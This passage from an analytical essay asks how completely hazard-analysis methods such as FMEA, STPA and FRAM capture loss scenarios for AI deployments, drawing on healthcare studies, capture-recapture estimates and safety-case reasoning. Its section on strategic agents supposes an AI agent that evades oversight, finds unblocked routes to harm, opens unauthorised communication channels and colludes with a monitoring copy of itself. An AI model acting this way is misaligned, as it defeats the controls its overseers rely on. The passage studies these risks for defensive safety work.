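Potts and colleagues also knew of dangers that both groups had largely missed. Earlier incident investigations and staff interviews strongly indicated that the most serious risks arise when patients move between organisations, for example between the clinic and their family doctor. The task diagram covered only work that the service controlled. Neither group mentioned safe needle handling, although the clinic takes blood samples. The HFMEA group discussed patients' understanding of their treatment but set the subject aside because it did not fit the structure of the process.

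Potts and colleagues recommend keeping a record of out-of-scope issues and regularly reviewing whether the scope should change. A coverage checker could do the same. If an engineer mentions the cloud provider in an interview, the checker can record the provider even though the diagram ends at the company's own servers.

### Hazard lists and recorded incidents

Past incident reports offer another test of completeness. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, asked two hospital teams to do FMEAs of the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers then searched three years of incident reports and found 22 within the scope of the analyses.

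The teams had identified the type of failure in 13 of the 22 incidents (59%). Of the nine they missed, two involved prescribing the drug by the wrong route and seven involved omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure.

The teams had nevertheless understood the process well. One of the researchers spent two weeks shadowing pharmacists, watched nurses prepare and give the drugs, and recorded the same main steps as the teams. So in a coverage check, an accurate control structure does not guarantee a complete list of loss scenarios.

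The 59% figure comes from 22 incidents in one hospital trust, and staff do not report everything that goes wrong, so it is not a general success rate for FMEA. Incident records also contain only dangers that have already caused an incident, which is a particular weakness for AI systems that companies have used for only a few months.

Shebl and colleagues also found problems with the ratings. FMEA teams usually score each failure for severity, probability and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three scores. Failures scored 3, 8 and 8 or 8, 3 and 8 both get 192. Raising the severity score by one point changes the first result to 256 and the second to 216. The scores only rank failures, so an 8 need not mean twice as severe as a 4, and multiplying them has no clear meaning. Two teams using these scores could easily disagree about which missing risks were significant enough to count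 as coverage gaps.

### Comparisons that include STPA

Neither healthcare study tested STPA, which might do better. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA with FMEA and fault tree analysis. They randomly divided 21 engineering and computing students into three groups of seven. The students analysed the software that controls train doors, anti-lock brakes and a system that warns pilots of a possible collision, and wrote their results on paper forms so that the quality of software tools would not affect the comparison.

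The students identified more distinct safety requirements with STPA, but took longer. They found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. The result is encouraging for STPA, but a count of requirements is a poor measure of completeness, because a student could write ten requirements about doors opening while the train is moving and none about doors closing on a passenger.

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues reached a less favourable result for STPA in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2017). They applied FMEA to a car's forward collision avoidance system, which warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not respond. They compared their findings with those of an earlier STPA of the same system and concluded that the two methods gave similar results.

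The study's FMEA covered software defects, communication errors between components, timing problems and attacks by hackers as well as broken parts, so it included many of the problems that STPA is supposed to be better at finding. The system was also fairly self-contained, with a driver, sensors and three controllers. The study gives good reason to doubt that STPA will always find more technical dangers than a well-run FMEA. It is less informative about an AI company, where managers, security staff and contractors all give commands.

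Another way to judge a method is to compare an analyst's list with a benchmark that other people have prepared. McCormack, Read and Hulme did this for STPA, FRAM and two other methods in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*. The analyst using STPA found the largest share of the benchmark risks and had the second-lowest rate of false alarms, which are listed risks that the benchmark does not contain. But only one analyst used each method, so the person using STPA may have been the best of the four.

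The benchmark may also be incomplete. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat and Salmon had experts re-examine participants' false alarms, and the experts thought these might be credible risks. An analyst who finds a credible risk that the benchmark omits can therefore score worse for it.

Dallat and Salmon also found that individual participants did poorly, but that pooling each group's analyses gave much better results. This is a practical reason to have several people analyse an AI system separately and then merge their lists. They could also use different methods, although this seems to be uncommon in radiation therapy. Of the 62 studies in the *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, 49 used a single method and 12 used two.

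### Judgements that others can inspect

Carlucci and colleagues (June 2026) regard such disagreement as normal for qualitative methods, which still rely on judgement but make it auditable. They present their own results as one defensible application of each method.

Anyone who looks at the London clinic's task diagram can see that it ends where the service's own work ends, and can object to that boundary. This is a good answer to the complaint that hazard analysis methods are subjective.

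An audit is much less useful for dangers that nobody wrote down. In the antibiotic analyses, the teams recorded no judgement about omitted doses, so a reader would have had none to question. To notice the gap, the reader would have had to think of omitted doses independently or look at the incident reports.

### Estimating how many loss scenarios are missing

If two analysts list hazards independently, the overlap between their lists can give a rough idea of how many hazards both have missed. This method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Zoologists catch some animals, mark them and let them go. If half the animals in a later catch have marks, the zoologists had probably marked about half the population.

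Suppose one analyst finds 30 loss scenarios, another finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The estimated total is:

30 × 24 / 18 = 40

The second analyst found 18 of the first analyst's 30 scenarios, or 60%. If her 24 scenarios are also 60% of all that exist, there are 24 / 0.6 = 40 in total. Together the analysts found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different scenarios, so about four would remain.

Potts and colleagues made this calculation for the London clinic, using a version of the formula that Chapman published in 1951. They counted each partial match as half a match and estimated that there were 190 risks in total. The two groups had listed about 110 different risks between them, which would leave about 80 that neither group found.

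The estimate depends on how people match the entries. If a stricter reader accepted only 12 of the 18 matches in the invented example, the estimated total would rise from 40 to 60. Matching is hard to do consistently. When two of the researchers at the clinic first compared the lists separately, their agreement was moderate. They then added the category of partial matches and settled the remaining differences by discussion.

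Shared blind spots are a more serious problem. Suppose there are 60 loss scenarios, and neither analyst can find 20 of them because they involve the cloud provider, which is missing from the diagram both analysts use. Of the other 40, the first analyst finds 75% and the second 60%, independently of each other. They again have 30 and 24 scenarios with 18 in common, so the estimate is still 40. That would mean four scenarios are missing, when the true number is 24.

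The estimate can also be too low when both analysts could find everything in principle but some dangers are much harder to notice. Suppose there are 52 scenarios. Both analysts find the 20 obvious ones, and each independently finds a quarter of the 32 obscure ones. Each list then has 28 scenarios, and 22 are on both:

28 × 28 / 22 ≈ 36

The analysts have found 34 different scenarios, so they would conclude that about two remain. In fact 18 remain, all of them obscure.

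The clinic's estimate has this weakness, because both groups worked from a diagram that left out communication with other services. It could also be too high, because the groups used different methods and described risks at different levels of detail, which would reduce the number of matches. The figure of 190 is best treated as a sign that many risks were probably missing.

Analysts who specialise can inflate the estimate much further. If one analyst looks mainly at network security and the other at staffing, they may identify only three of the same scenarios, and the formula gives a total of 240.

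If two analysts given the same task produce findings that overlap little, there is good reason to keep looking. Agreement is weaker evidence that the analysis is complete, since it may come from their having had the same training and worked from the same diagram. The company can make agreement more meaningful by having them draw separate control structures, one from system documents and the other from interviews with staff.

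### Agents that might act strategically

The estimates above assume that hazards do not change while analysts look for them, but an AI agent trying to avoid oversight could search for whatever the analysts had overlooked.

Suppose an accident can happen in 100 equally likely ways, and a company finds and blocks 95 of them. It has removed 95% of the risk. But if an agent is deliberately trying to cause the same harm and can find the other five, the company may only have delayed it. A few missing scenarios therefore matter more when the AI system might act strategically.

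FRAM is poorly suited to analyzing a strategic agent because it assumes that people and systems are doing their best. Carlucci and colleagues point out that none of their four FRAM patterns requires strategic intent. The patterns are still relevant to a strategic agent, which could exploit safeguards that had weakened for ordinary reasons. Carlucci and colleagues also had to override FRAM's assumption that technology's performance varies little, because the performance of AI agents varies a good deal.

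STPA copes better because analysts can ask whether a command could be dangerous without knowing whether the controller would give it by mistake or on purpose. One of the monitors in Mylius' example is a second copy of the agent's model, and he allows that the two copies might cooperate against the company.

Even so, a strategic agent could undermine the analysis in ways that a faulty pump could not. One of Mylius' hazards is that the agent creates unauthorised communication channels, which would make the control structure incomplete even if it was accurate when the analyst drew it. An analyst can list this hazard and recommend monitoring for it, but cannot ask four questions about each command sent through a channel that nobody knows exists.

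Incident records are less reliable here too. A year without recorded incidents might mean that an agent has not tried to cause harm, or that it has avoided detection. The comparison that exposed the omitted doses worked because hospital staff had noticed and reported them. Asking a red team to defeat the safeguards also helps, because its members look for what the analysts overlooked, but their skill limits what they can find.

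### Language models as hazard analysts

A company could try to make its list more complete by asking a language model for more scenarios, as Carlucci and colleagues did in their STPA. They also used models with their other two methods. For STECA, they used a model to help work through the description of a typical developer and check their findings against other sources. For FRAM, they used one to generate possible links between activities and ways normal variation could add up to harm.

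Readers are advised to treat the loss scenarios and patterns from a hazard analysis as candidates rather than a complete list. Human reviewers can delete an unrealistic scenario fairly easily, but to find a missing one they have to redo the analyst's work. They may be less inclined to do that after reading a long and plausible list.

Grouping similar scenarios into types makes a long list manageable, but it can hide an unusual scenario if the detail that made it important is lost. Two of the types in the paper are procedural delay and missing or delayed feedback. "Procedural delay" could cover both a manager who is slow to answer the telephone and a rule that nobody may stop the agent during a product launch. These need different remedies, so a checker should keep the original scenarios as well as the types.

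Mylius is more hopeful and thinks models that reason at length before answering could soon contribute much more reliably to safety work. Better reasoning would help a model work out the consequences of a command, but it would not help the model discover that contractors share a login if none of the documents it receives mentions this.

Running a model twice is also a poor substitute for a second analyst. Suppose each run produces 40 scenarios and 38 appear in both. The capture-recapture estimate of the total is 42, which makes the list look almost complete. But the two runs share the same training and documents, so the overlap mostly shows that the model is consistent.

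A company could measure what a model adds by giving it the documents for a system whose dangers engineers have already confirmed, but not their list. The company would count how many of those dangers the model found, how many credible new ones it proposed, and how long people spent removing false leads. It could also give human analysts the same documents to see which dangers only the people found and which only the model found. Those differences would be more useful than the total number of scenarios, because a model that finds fewer dangers than a human team could still be worth using if it finds some that the team missed.

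### What a clean result is worth

A coverage check needs only one confirmed loss scenario to show that a safety case has a gap. If engineers confirm that the coding agent can expose medical records, and the safety case does not address this, the case has a gap no matter how many other dangers the analysts missed.

A check that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its safety case has a significant gap. It orders a check that would find such a gap 80% of the time and never reports one that does not exist. If the check finds nothing, the chance of a gap falls to:

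(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.17

If the check would find a gap only 40% of the time, the chance falls only to about 38%. A second, fully independent check of the better kind would reduce the 17% to about 4%, but it would stay at 17% if the second team had exactly the same blind spots as the first.

The company does not know whether its check finds 80% of the gaps or 40%. To find out, it would need a complete list of gaps, which would make the check unnecessary. The healthcare studies are only a rough guide, because they involved other methods and much simpler systems than an AI company. The HFMEA group found 37% of the SWIFT group's risks, counting partial matches as half, and the antibiotic teams had identified the type of failure in 59% of the recorded incidents.

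A company can therefore support but not prove the side-claim that Bloomfield and Rushby require, that it has identified every hazard. A narrower claim would be easier to defend. The company could state which losses it considered, where it drew the boundary, who searched for hazards and how far their separate lists agreed, and attach the list of issues that nobody analysed. A reviewer who saw the cloud provider on that list could then ask for an analysis of it before the company deployed the agent.
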